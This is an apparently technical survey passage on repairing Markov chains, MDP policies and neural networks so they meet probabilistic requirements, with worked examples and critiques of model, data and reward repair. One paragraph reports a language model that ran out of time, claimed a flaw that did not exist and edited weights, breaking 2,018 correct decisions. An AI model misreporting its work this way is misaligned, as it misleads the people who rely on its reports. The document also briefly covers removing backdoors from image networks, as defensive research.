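- Each row of $Z$ sums to 0, so each row of $P'$ still sums to 1.
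- A state is controllable if its row in $Z$ has a nonzero entry. The transitions out of all other states keep their probabilities.
- The repair neither adds nor removes transitions, so $P'(i,j) = 0$ exactly when $P(i,j) = 0$.

The solution function $f(v)$ gives the satisfaction probability of the repaired chain. For a requirement of at least $t$, the problem is then

$$\min_v\ g(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(v) \ge t, \qquad 0 < P(i,j) + Z(i,j) < 1 \ \text{ for every changed entry.}$$

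The cost $g$ is typically a weighted sum of squares, $w_1v_1^2 + \dots + w_rv_r^2$.

For the arm, let $v_1$ raise $x$ and $v_2$ lower $y$. With equal weights, the smallest repair raises $x$ from 0.8 to about 0.854 and lowers $y$ from 0.5 to about 0.487. If $v_1$ has ten times the weight of $v_2$, because a better gripper is expensive, the smallest repair raises $x$ only to 0.837 and lowers $y$ to 0.414. Changing the model "as little as possible" is therefore defined only once someone has chosen the weights.

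The user also chooses which corrections to allow. Bartocci and colleagues, for example, simulate a die with coin tosses. One repair uses the same biased coin for every toss, and another uses three coins with different biases.

Keeping the same transitions ensures that the solution function stays valid. It also means that a repair can make a possible collision as improbable as we like, but not impossible.

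Sometimes no correction is enough. For one small chain with a single unknown $v$ between −0.5 and 0.5, the solution function is

$$f(v) = \frac{8v^2+2}{4v^2+3} = 2 - \frac{4}{4v^2+3}.$$

This is smallest at $v = 0$, the unrepaired chain, where it equals 2/3, and it rises towards 1 at both ends of the range. The requirement was a probability of at most 0.3, so no repair with this $Z$ is feasible. A different $Z$, with other controllable states, might make repair possible.

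With more unknowns, infeasibility is harder to recognize. Solvers for such problems usually search locally, starting from $v = 0$ (no change), so they can miss a repair that exists. Bartocci and colleagues suggest restarting from another point, or proving infeasibility with Lagrange duality, a standard technique for deriving bounds on constrained optimization problems.

### How far a repair moves the probabilities

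A small correction to the parameters can have a large effect on the satisfaction probability. Bartocci and colleagues state that the original and repaired chains are $\varepsilon$-bisimilar, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest value in $Z$. This does not imply that the probability of a property changes by at most $\varepsilon$, although Ghosh and colleagues explain it as meaning that any path probability in the repaired chain is within $\varepsilon$ of the original one.

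The definition concerns single steps. Two states are $\varepsilon$-bisimilar if they have the same labels and, for any set of next states that one can move to, the other moves to a matching set with at least the same probability minus $\varepsilon$. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove what follows for whole runs. Over $k$ steps, the probabilities of any property differ by at most

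$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k \le k\varepsilon,$$

and no smaller bound holds in general. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a probability can move by up to 0.096 in ten steps and by up to 0.63 in a hundred.

The definition covers sets of next states, so $\varepsilon$ has to account for all the probability that a repair moves within a row. If a row of $Z$ is $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.1)$ and the four next states behave differently, the repair moves 0.2, although the largest entry is 0.1. It is safer to add up the positive entries in each row and use the largest total as $\varepsilon$.

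Without a deadline, $k$ has no limit and the bound becomes useless. Consider a machine that finishes its job with probability 0.001 in each step, breaks down with probability 0.001, and otherwise carries on. It eventually finishes with probability 0.5. A repair changes these probabilities to 0.0019 and 0.0001. No entry changes by more than 0.0009, but the machine now eventually finishes with probability 0.95.

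*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives a bound that still works here: $\varepsilon$ times the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the run is still going. Without a deadline, this sum is the expected length of a run. The machine runs for 500 steps on average, so the bound is $500 \times 0.0009 = 0.45$, which is exactly the change in its success probability. A correction therefore has to be much smaller in a system with long runs to have the same limited effect.

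### A repair that lands on the threshold

The lane-changing controller met its original requirement, to change lane or slow down with probability above 0.99. Ghosh and colleagues then tried a stricter demand, that it slow down with probability above 0.8:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{>0.8}[F\,\text{reducedSpeed}].$$

They allowed two corrections, $p$ and $q$, to the transition probabilities. Parametric model checking turned the requirement into

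$$0.8 < 0.0001\,(-20000\,pq + 16700\,p + 9800\,q + 1817).$$

Without any correction, the right-hand side is 0.1817, so the controller is far from meeting the requirement. Minimizing $p^2 + q^2$ gave $p = 0.3609$ and $q = 0.0601$. Most of the correction goes into $p$ because $p$ has the larger effect. Inserting these numbers gives

$$0.0001\,(-433.8 + 6027.0 + 589.0 + 1817) = 0.7999.$$

The repaired controller, with the published numbers, violates the requirement it was meant to satisfy.

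This is to be expected, because the smallest repair always lies exactly on the threshold. If a repair overshot it, a slightly smaller correction would also meet the requirement. Because the requirement uses ">", a model on the threshold fails, so strictly speaking there is no smallest repair, only repairs that come closer and closer to the threshold. The solver returned a point on the threshold, and rounding to four decimals moved it to the wrong side. Rounding both numbers up, to 0.3610 and 0.0602, would have given 0.8001.

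The case also contradicts the explanation of $\varepsilon$ above. The satisfaction probability changes by about 0.62, while the larger correction is 0.36 and the two corrections add up to only 0.42.

Other repairs have ended up equally close to the threshold. In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues deliberately altered a protocol for anonymous communication so that a probability rose, then used their program to bring it back down to its original value. In all six versions of the protocol, the final probability was still above that value, for example 0.332 instead of 0.323. They count these repairs as successful because the values are close, but all six violate a requirement that the probability not exceed its original value.

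Adding a small margin to the target solves the rounding problem. If we aim for 0.81 instead of 0.8 in the lane-change formula, the solution becomes roughly $p = 0.368$ and $q = 0.058$, provided all transition probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The repair objective increases by only about 3.5%. We then have to check the model again with the rounded numbers that will go into the controller.

Rounding usually matters less than estimation error, though. The uncorrected parameters are estimates, and a repair that only just meets the threshold fails if one of them is slightly worse than estimated. The margin should therefore be based on the intervals for these parameters. Suppose we can improve only the arm's pick and know from trials that $y$ is at most 0.538. The pick has to succeed with probability 0.857 if $y$ equals its estimate of 0.5, and with probability 0.867 in the worst case.

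### Repairing the data

The third case in the lane-change study reverses the requirement, so that the car should slow down with probability below 0.1. The solver reported that no model repair exists. $p = -0.05$ would be enough according to the formula alone, so the limits on the transition probabilities presumably ruled it out. Ghosh and colleagues then changed the data instead of the model.

Data repair gives each data point $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means dropping the point. It looks for the smallest change to the data such that the model trained on the weighted data meets the requirement:

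$$\min_w\ \sum_i (1-w_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_{\theta(w)} \models \varphi, \qquad \theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta\ \text{loss}(\theta, w).$$

$M_{\theta(w)} \models \varphi$ means that the model with parameters $\theta(w)$ satisfies the requirement $\varphi$. The problem is difficult because every choice of weights requires training a new model, so one optimization problem contains another. For a Markov chain, however, training only means computing frequencies, so the transition probabilities are simple fractions in the weights. Substituting them into the solution function gives the same kind of problem as model repair.

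Suppose the arm's $x = 0.8$ came from 80 successes in 100 trials. If each failure counts with weight $w$, the estimate becomes

$$x = \frac{80}{80 + 20w},$$

which reaches the required 6/7 at $w = 2/3$. If we may only keep or drop whole trials, we have to drop seven of the 20 failures.

Ghosh and colleagues (2018) applied both kinds of repair to a wireless network. Sensor nodes in a 3×3 grid pass messages towards a base station, and a node that receives a message either ignores it or tries to forward it. The requirement limits the expected number of forwarding attempts between opposite corners of the grid. It has no probability threshold, but an expected total can be computed from the transition probabilities in much the same way as a probability.

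The fitted model met the limit of 100 attempts. For the limit of 40, model repair lowered the probability of ignoring a message by 0.045 in the rows nearest to and farthest from the base station, and by 0.04 elsewhere. For the limit of 19, where model repair was infeasible, they used data repair with one unknown for each of three groups of records:

| Probability | Estimate from all data | Relative weight of the unfavourable records | Estimate after data repair |
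| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forwarding succeeds | 0.4 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |
| Node next to the base station ignores a message | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| Node near the source ignores a message | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.05 |

With these estimates, the model meets the limit of 19. But if the data contain 1,000 forwarding attempts, the 600 failures now together count for only 0.006 of one successful attempt. The method searches for a minimal change, but here that change removes nearly all the evidence that forwarding can fail.

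### Does the repair change anything outside the model?

This data repair does not improve the real network. Its nodes still fail to forward a message 60% of the time, and a message still needs between 40 and 100 attempts on average. The repaired model no longer describes that network. Similarly, dropping seven of the arm's failures from the data makes the model pass at 0.75, but the arm still succeeds with probability 0.667.

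This objection applies to model repair too. Changing a transition probability in a file doesn't change the system that the file describes.

One reply is that the designer chooses some of the parameters. If the chain is the car's controller and picks actions at random with the chain's probabilities, then installing the repaired probabilities changes how the car drives. The definition of model repair allows for this, because the user declares which states are controllable. Bartocci and colleagues, for example, repaired a model of the internet's domain name system in which an attacker tries to guess two numbers to plant a false address on a server. The server's operator can't control how fast the attacker guesses or how popular a website is, but can choose the range of one of the numbers, so the repair changes only this range. In the model with ten address requests, 47 possible values are enough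 to keep the probability of a successful attack below 0.05.

Pathak and colleagues distinguish the environment from the strategy just as clearly. Their robot crosses a grid with some fatal squares, using a strategy it learned by reinforcement learning. The environment is an MDP, the strategy is a separate Markov chain, and the repair changes only the strategy.

I think this reply works in such cases, but the method doesn't check whether a state is really controllable. The lane-changing chain mixes decisions with their consequences. The controller decides whether the car starts to change lane, but completing the change also depends on the traffic. A software update could correct the first kind of probability by 0.36, but it can't be relied on to do the same for the second. Changing even a true decision can have side effects that the model omits. If all nodes in a network ignore fewer messages,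 for instance, the channel may become congested and forwarding may fail more often.

Data repair can also change parameters that are not controllable, which model repair cannot. In the wireless case, model repair could adjust only the probabilities of ignoring a message. Data repair also changed the probability of successful forwarding, which is probably why it found a solution where model repair had none.

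Ghosh and colleagues justify data repair differently, arguing that some training data are corrupt and that dropping them should bring the model closer to the truth. Their formulation also lets the user fix the weight of reliable data points at 1. This is reasonable if we know which data are corrupt, but then we can drop those points, retrain and check the model without any optimization. The optimization chooses points by their effect on the requirement, and for a safety requirement the points with the greatest effect are usually the recorded failures, whether those records are accurate or corrupt.

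A sound repair of corrupt data needs evidence of corruption that doesn't depend on the requirement. *CaDO* (2026) gets such evidence for training sets of causal-reasoning questions by translating the questions into formal notation, computing the correct answers and comparing them with the labels. More than 95% of the examples it flags are defective, and it flags at most 1% of the clean ones. But it misses many defects. In one data set, it found only about half of the questions in which someone had removed or reversed a causal link. Records of forwarding attempts usually can't be checked this way, because they have no correct answer to compute.

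The objection has much less force if the data are examples of how to behave, because these are instructions, and correcting an instruction doesn't falsify a measurement. The example drives for the lane-changing car are at least partly of this kind. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) repairs only the demonstrations that violate a formal description of the task, then trains a policy by reinforcement learning. The repaired demonstrations must still be physically possible. The policy also still needs a check, because training is designed to maximize the probability of meeting the description but doesn't guarantee that this probability reaches any particular threshold.

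So data repair seems acceptable for demonstrations and for data with independently proven defects, but I would not use it on measurements of the surroundings. For those, a solution like the one for the wireless network is useful only as a design target that shows engineers roughly how reliable forwarding would have to become.

### Repairing the reward

Reward repair avoids the objection because it changes what the controller aims for and leaves the transition probabilities alone. In the overtaking example of Ghosh and colleagues, the learned reward of a state is a weighted sum of three features:

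$$0.38\,\phi_1 + 0.29\,\phi_2 + 1.21\,\phi_3.$$

Here $\phi_1$ describes the lane, $\phi_2$ is the distance from the nearest unsafe state, and $\phi_3$ marks the end of the manoeuvre. With this reward, the car hits the van from the state just behind it, $S_1$, as described earlier. The repair looks for the smallest change to the weights such that

$$Q(S_1, \text{left}) > Q(S_1, \text{forward}),$$

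where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the car can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The weight of $\phi_2$ rises from 0.29 to 0.39, the other two stay the same, and the new policy moves left.

This constraint only ranks two actions in one state and sets no probability threshold. According to the policies that Ghosh and colleagues list, the car already moved left in its starting state before the repair. If every move succeeds, the car never reaches $S_1$ from there, so a limit on the probability of a collision from the starting state would have accepted the unrepaired policy. The repair helps if the car can enter $S_1$ some other way. Guaranteeing a probability would still require checking the chain that the new policy induces.

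### Searching in larger models

The method of Bartocci and colleagues needs the solution function, and the time to compute it grows quickly with the number of states. For the attack on the name system, computing it took 0.4 seconds for a model with 10 states and almost nine hours for one with 14,992 states. The number of states did not affect the optimization that followed.

Sequential convex programming avoids the solution function. It works directly with the equations for the individual states, in which parameters multiply unknown probabilities. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs*, proceed as follows:

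1. Guess the parameters and compute the probability for every state by ordinary model checking.
2. Replace each product of two unknowns with a linear approximation that is accurate near the guess.
3. Solve the resulting linear program, allowing the values to move only within a limited range around the guess, called the trust region.
4. Check the new parameters by ordinary model checking. If they meet the requirement, stop. If they are only an improvement, continue from them with a larger trust region. If they are no improvement, go back and shrink the region.

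For the arm with $y = 0.5$ and the guess $x = 0.8$, the equations give $p_1 = 0.667$ and $p_2 = 0.833$. The product $x\,p_2$ is then approximately $0.8\,p_2 + 0.833\,x - 0.667$. Together with $p_2 = 0.5\,p_1 + 0.5$, this gives

$$p_1 \approx 1.389\,x - 0.444,$$

which reaches 0.75 at $x = 0.86$. The true probability at this value is 0.754, so one step is enough. In general, the approximation may be wrong, but the model check in step 4 prevents the method from returning parameters that fail.

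The largest test was a satellite that has to complete an orbit without a collision but can observe its position only now and then. The parameters belong to the satellite's own policy, so the operator can choose them. Some results, with a time limit of 20 minutes, were:

| Model | States | Parameters | Required probability | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite, coarse time steps | 6,265 | 231 | 0.9 | 14 s |
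| The same | 6,265 | 231 | 0.95 | no solution found |
| The same, policy with memory | 31,325 | 2,555 | 0.95 | 146 s |
| Satellite, fine time steps | 217,561 | 10,042 | 0.995 | 370 s |
| Drone, policy with memory | 32,403 | 12,286 | 0.99 | 160 s |

The second row shows only that the search failed, so the requirement may still be feasible. For models with two parameters, a simpler method that tries many parameter values was fastest.

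These searches start from the middle of the allowed range instead of the learned values and stop at the first parameters that meet the requirement, so the repaired model may be far from the original. An earlier paper, *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2017), includes a penalty for changing the model. Its method repaired a communication protocol with 17,415 states in 22 seconds, reaching 0.79 against a limit of 0.9. A simulation-based method took 2.4 seconds, but its repair had about five times the penalty and went further below the limit, to 0.58.

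The greedy method of Pathak and colleagues is simpler. It uses model checking to find how dangerous each state is, then shifts probability from more dangerous next states to safer ones, a few states at a time. For a robot on a grid with 65,537 states, this lowered the probability of a fatal step from 0.13 to almost 0 in about three minutes. With over a million states, it lowered the probability from 0.105 to 0.036, still well above the limit of 0.001.

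Work from 2026 has concentrated on the search. The methods above can get stuck in a local optimum and miss a better repair elsewhere, so Chi and colleagues added a global search that repeatedly divides the parameter range into smaller boxes. On 2,997 benchmarks, it solved fewer problems than their previous optimizer, but where both succeeded, it was usually faster and often found slightly better values. If the search uses their fitted polynomial, which can be wrong at some points, a candidate repair still needs an ordinary model check.

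Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, do without the list of states altogether. They simulate runs and estimate from them how the result changes with each parameter, using the identity

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[r\ \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log \Pr(\text{run})\right],$$

where $r$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 otherwise. For the arm, a successful run with $n$ picks contributes $n/x$, and a failed run contributes 0. The average at $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.5$ is 1.389, the same slope as in the linear approximation above. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and following it uphill doesn't guarantee the best solution. The method handles models far too large for solving equations, and even models with infinitely many states. For such a model, the final check can't use the equations either, so it has to be statistical.

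## Repairing a neural network and checking it again

The small network from the section on random inputs, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$, keeps its output at or below 0.5 with probability 0.875. Suppose the requirement is 0.95. If we replace the 1 with an adjustable number $b$ between 0.5 and 1.5, the satisfaction probability is

$$1 - \frac{(1.5-b)^2}{2},$$

so raising $b$ to 1.184 is enough. This looks as easy as repairing the robot arm. But only 7.5% of the inputs had to change from unsafe to safe, while the new $b$ lowers the output on every input with $x_1+x_2 > 1$, which is half of them. A transition probability in a Markov chain acts only in the states where it occurs. A weight acts on every input that activates its unit.

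The formula also depends on there being only one unit. For a network with hundreds of units in several layers, no manageable formula links the weights to the satisfaction probability.

### How hard the problem is

A second difference from Markov chains is that checking proposed weights for a network with continuous inputs is a hard problem in itself. For a Markov chain, checking proposed transition probabilities only requires solving linear equations.

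Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, formalizes repair as the problem of deciding whether we can change at most $k$ weights so that every input in a given set has an acceptable output. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, such as multiples of 0.001 between −10 and 10, this problem is in the class $\Sigma_2^p$. We can check a proposed solution to an NP problem quickly, but for one in $\Sigma_2^p$ we would need the help of a machine that solves NP problems instantly. Here, we would use that machine to search for an input on which the repaired network fails.

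If the weights may be any real numbers, the problem lies in $\exists\forall\mathbb{R}$, the class of questions of the form "are there real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold?" This class is one step above ETR, the class for feasibility in parametric Markov chains, whose questions have only the "are there" part. The conditions are polynomial because unknown weights multiply each other. For example, $\mathrm{relu}(w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x))$ leads to linear conditions when only $x$ is unknown, but making the weights unknown too introduces the product $w_1w_2x$.

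Both results are upper limits on the difficulty. Wurm conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in each class but has no proof. Both results also concern requirements that must hold for every input. Wurm lists requirements that must hold for a given proportion of inputs as unstudied, so the exact difficulty of repairing a network to meet a probability threshold is unknown.

### Propose, verify, return the failure

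Practical methods alternate between searching for new weights and checking them with a verifier. If the check fails, the search tries again using information about the failure. For all-or-nothing requirements, this information is an input that produced a bad output, and the next weights must produce acceptable outputs for all such inputs found so far.

Such a loop may never end, because each repair may create a new bad input. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that the loop ends for some simpler models and shows that it need not end in a general setting, but leaves the question open for neural networks. In practice, people limit the number of rounds.

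### A language model that writes the weights

Gross uses this loop with a large language model as the search and Storm as the verifier. The language model receives the MDP as program code, a PCTL requirement, a description of the task and the shape of the network. The pipeline then has three steps:

1. The language model writes all the weights. It also lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends in each, and the program runs the network on these states to catch slips such as a transposed matrix.
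2. Storm computes the best actions in every state where the outcome is still open. The language model sees up to 200 states in which its network chooses differently and edits the weights, for at most five rounds.
3. COOL-MC builds the induced chain, and Storm computes the satisfaction probability. If it is too low, the language model receives this probability, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states and one simulated run, and edits the weights again. This step also has at most five rounds.

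The feedback in the third step does not mark the states that cause the violation, so the language model has to identify them from the program code. The pipeline returns the best network Storm has checked. Because each check is an exact calculation, repeating it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each did three runs on every task:

| Task | Best possible probability | Runs | Passed as first written |
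| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross a frozen lake | 0.822 | 6 | 6 |
| Complete two taxi jobs | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Turn a capital of 5 into 50 by trading | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Complete two taxi jobs with a fuel reserve | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Gross bases the main result on the 18 runs from the first three tasks. In every run, the network reached the best possible probability before receiving any feedback.

The fourth task has the requirement

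$$\Pr\nolimits_{\ge 1}\big[\neg(\text{passenger} \land \text{fuel} < 4)\ U\ \text{jobs done} = 2\big],$$

so the taxi may never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel until it has finished both jobs. All six runs ended with a network that meets it. In one run, the first network had satisfaction probability 0, and the corrections in step 2 repaired it. Another is the run mentioned in the first section, in which a correction broke the requirement. Its first network already had probability 1, although it chose a best action in only 37.9% of the states. Raising this share to 98.4% in step 2 reduced the probability to 0, and one round of feedback from Storm restored it.

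A network can choose the right action in 98.4% of states and still fail on every run, because that percentage counts all states equally, including those the policy never reaches. Thousands of wrong actions in unreached states do no harm, but a single one in a state that every run passes through is enough to break the requirement.

These results provide more evidence about writing networks than about repairing them, because 23 of the 24 networks met their requirement as first written, and the feedback from Storm repaired only one, which the previous step had broken. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units. Even at this size, the language models gave weights of the wrong shape in 40 of their 95 answers, usually because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few. Gross suggests using the third step on policies trained by reinforcement learning, which would be a better test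 of repair.

### An earlier method with a convergence guarantee

*Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2017) introduced DIGITS, a method that repairs small decision programs, including learned classifiers, to meet probabilistic requirements. Its first example is a program that hires applicants from the ten best universities. One applicant in ten belongs to a minority. The rank of an applicant's university is normally distributed with standard deviation 10 and a mean of 15 for the minority and 10 for everyone else. The minority's hiring rate must be more than 0.8 times the majority's. The rates are 23% for the minority and 32% for the majority, a ratio of 0.72 (the paper gives about 0.6), so the program fails this requirement.

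The user marks the constants that may change, here the two ends of the accepted range. DIGITS then works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of applicants from the assumed population.
2. For each way of dividing the sample into "hire" and "reject", ask a logic solver for constants that produce this division.
3. Check whether the resulting program meets the requirement, and compute the probability that it decides differently from the original.
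4. Return the passing program with the lowest such probability.

In the example, DIGITS might return a program that accepts the top 15 universities. The hiring rates are then 42% and 51%, a ratio of 0.83. Accepting the top 14 would also meet the requirement, while changing 16% of decisions instead of 19%. A larger sample brings the search closer to the smallest repair.

A sample of $n$ applicants has $2^n$ divisions, but most of them are impossible. No range includes ranks 12 and 17 but leaves out 15, so DIGITS can skip every division that would require one. For one decision tree and 50 samples, DIGITS called the solver for about 3,000 of about $10^{15}$ divisions. *Efficient Synthesis with Probabilistic Constraints* (2019) proves that the number of calls grows only polynomially with the sample size.

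The convergence guarantee needs a target program with some room around it. More exactly, every allowed program that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs must also meet the requirement. For any $\varepsilon \le \alpha$, DIGITS then finds a passing program within $\varepsilon$ of the target, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the sample size is at least

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(4\log_2\frac{2}{\delta} + 8k\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

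Here $k$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the adjustable program can divide in every possible way. It is 2 for a range with two adjustable ends. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 3,000 samples.

The smallest repair has no such room because it only just meets the requirement, like the smallest repair of a Markov chain. The theorem therefore guarantees a program close to some target, where the target passes with a margin. DIGITS still approaches the smallest repair if such targets exist arbitrarily close to it.

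Albarghouthi and colleagues tested DIGITS on three decision trees and three linear classifiers that predict high or low income from at most three features. They required the rate of "high income" predictions for women to be at least 0.85 times the rate for men. DIGITS found repairs for all six within ten minutes per problem. The repaired trees differed from the originals on 3% to 14% of inputs, and the best repairs of the linear classifiers differed on 4% to 6%.

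Allowing more constants to change often made the result worse. For one linear classifier, the repair changed 20% of decisions with five adjustable constants but only 4% with two, because the search with five constants got through only ten samples in the time available. Each experiment used between 8 and 661 samples, far fewer than the formula requires for a precision of 0.05. FairSquare, the sound verifier from the section on random inputs, checks the final repaired program, so the verdict doesn't depend on the number of samples. It does depend on the assumed population, which Albarghouthi and colleagues fitted to data.

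### Measured repairs and proved repairs

Such exact checks are infeasible for larger networks, so most methods judge a repair by testing it. One example is SHARPEN, from *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A repair counts as successful if the violation rate measured on data and the drop in accuracy are both within chosen limits. SHARPEN estimates how much each unit contributes to the wrong outputs, then uses an evolutionary search to adjust the weights of the units that contribute most.

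One test of SHARPEN involved backdoors, hidden patterns that make a network assign any image to a class chosen by an attacker. In the image network VGG13, SHARPEN reduced the backdoors' success rate by 98.7% on average, and accuracy fell by about 1%. It reduced unfairness in two small networks by 78% on average, with a 1.8% loss in accuracy. To find the suspicious units in a backdoored network, however, SHARPEN compares it with a clean version from before the attack, and anyone who has that version could use it instead of repairing the infected one.

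Sun and colleagues repaired the backdoors with 1,000 test images and measured the result on the rest, which number 2,925 in their smallest image data set. Even if the backdoor worked on none of these, we could conclude only with 95% confidence that it works on at most about 0.1% of such images. That is a probabilistic guarantee, but only for one trigger and one source of images.

A proved repair covers every input in a stated region. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) requires a network to make the same decision for similar people, meaning those who differ only in attributes such as sex or age. Its method, ProF, starts from a list of people whom the network treats unfairly. For each of them, it bounds the network's internal values over all similar people and trains the earlier layers to narrow these bounds. It then solves an optimization problem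 for the last layer, and the solution guarantees that each person on the list gets the same decision as everyone similar to them.

The guarantee covers only the people on the list and those similar to them. Ma and colleagues also report that unfairness fell by 95.93% on the full data sets and by 93.16% on the entire input space, but these reductions were measured, not proved. The proof alone gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability equal to the total probability of the regions it covers. If the people in those regions make up 2% of the population, the bound is 0.02, however fair the network is to everyone else.

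In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) tested a controller for a simulated car in 1,000 runs and saw no failure. With confidence 0.95, this puts the failure probability at no more than 0.3%, which would meet a requirement that runs be safe with probability at least 0.99. But their verifier, which tracks all states the car might reach, found a possible violation after three steps. Their repair method looks for an earlier action that avoids the violation and changes the controller only there. The controller divides the states into small cells, and the repair changed the action in 39 of them in 42 seconds. The repaired controller then passed verification.

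The simulated runs almost never visited several of the repaired cells. The danger in those cells may be real but rare, or it may exist only because the verifier overestimates what the car can reach. The repair was necessary either way under a worst-case requirement, but it may not have been under a requirement of 0.99.

### What a repair breaks

Suppose a repair corrects 300 of 10,000 decisions and makes 100 others wrong. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but people who relied on the old model now face 100 new errors. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) measured such losses for 16 repair methods, along with robustness to small disturbances and fairness between groups. No method achieved the best repairs while also improving accuracy and preserving the other properties. The methods also worked less well on larger models.

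Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, counted the side effects of individual repairs. Their networks decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to automated planning or must go to a physicist. Four rules govern this decision, and the main networks have 433 parameters. Nusrat and Nusrat planted flaws through the training data, for example by having one rule apply only when another did too, so that the network never learned the first. They then gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and the written rules, but no data or tools.

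It identified the flaw in 16 of 18 networks, and its edits removed all 16 flaws, changing a median of three parameters. In a test on about 420,000 requests, 14 of the 16 repairs made no correct decisions wrong, and the other two made 2 and 18 wrong. A search of about 20 million further requests per repair found that two of those 14 repairs had each made one correct decision wrong.

Repairing a network that had no flaw did far more damage. In one case, the language model ran out of time, reported a flaw that didn't exist, and changed two parameters, which made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

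Retraining on 200,000 correctly labelled requests also repaired the networks. With the original training settings, it spoiled a median of 3 decisions but changed nearly every parameter. The smaller repair has the advantage that a physicist can read its three-parameter edit, but reading it does not replace testing. Testing all the networks in the main experiment against the written rules took 0.4 seconds and exposed every flaw.

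### Checking the network that will run

Some of the language model's edits contained weights as large as $2 \times 10^7$. They worked in the test, but many systems run networks with 16-bit numbers to save time, and the usual 16-bit format can't represent finite numbers above 65,504. Every edit with weights of $10^5$ or more failed in this format. In most cases, the network's score became undefined for every request. Because the network alerts a physicist only if the score is positive, all requests then went to automated planning, including every one that a physicist should have seen. One repair with weights of $5 \times 10^4$, which fit in the format, still fell to 78.5% accuracy.

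A proof that assumed exact arithmetic, as most of the proofs in earlier sections do, would not have prevented this. The proof therefore has to cover the network that will run, with its weights rounded and its arithmetic at the precision of the machine that will use it. Wurm makes the related point that when a search method treats weights as real numbers and rounds them at the end, the rounded network is a solution to a different problem. For policies in an MDP, COOL-MC can query the 16-bit network directly, so checking the deployed version needs no new method. For continuous inputs, the bounds have to include the rounding errors.

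The repaired network also has to meet every earlier requirement, including those it met before the repair. When Gross checked the six taxi networks written only to complete two jobs against the fuel-reserve requirement, four met it with probability 1 and two with probability 0, a difference that could not be predicted from the job-completion result.

Rechecking everything can take a lot of computation, so some methods limit what a repair can change. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a controller that has a safety proof, then add an obstacle that the proof doesn't cover. They keep the old controller and proof everywhere except in a box around the obstacle, and construct a new proof for the box. They must also check crossings of the box's boundary, because the system could leave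 the box in a state from which the old proof no longer guarantees safety. The repair succeeded for all the obstacles they tried, but reduced the controller's reward by 16% on average.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) does something similar for ordinary networks. It adds a small patch network that corrects one region of inputs and, if a constant in the patch is large enough, leaves the output unchanged in every linear piece of the network that doesn't touch the region. (Given the 16-bit failures, the size of that constant needs checking too.)

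If a repair provably changes a network's outputs only on a set of inputs whose total probability is $q$, it can lower the probability of meeting any earlier requirement by at most $q$. For example, a network that met a requirement with probability 0.995 still meets it with probability at least 0.993 after a repair with $q = 0.002$. For a controller, $q$ is the probability that a run ever reaches a state where the repair changed the action. This can be close to 1 even if the repair changed the action in only one state.
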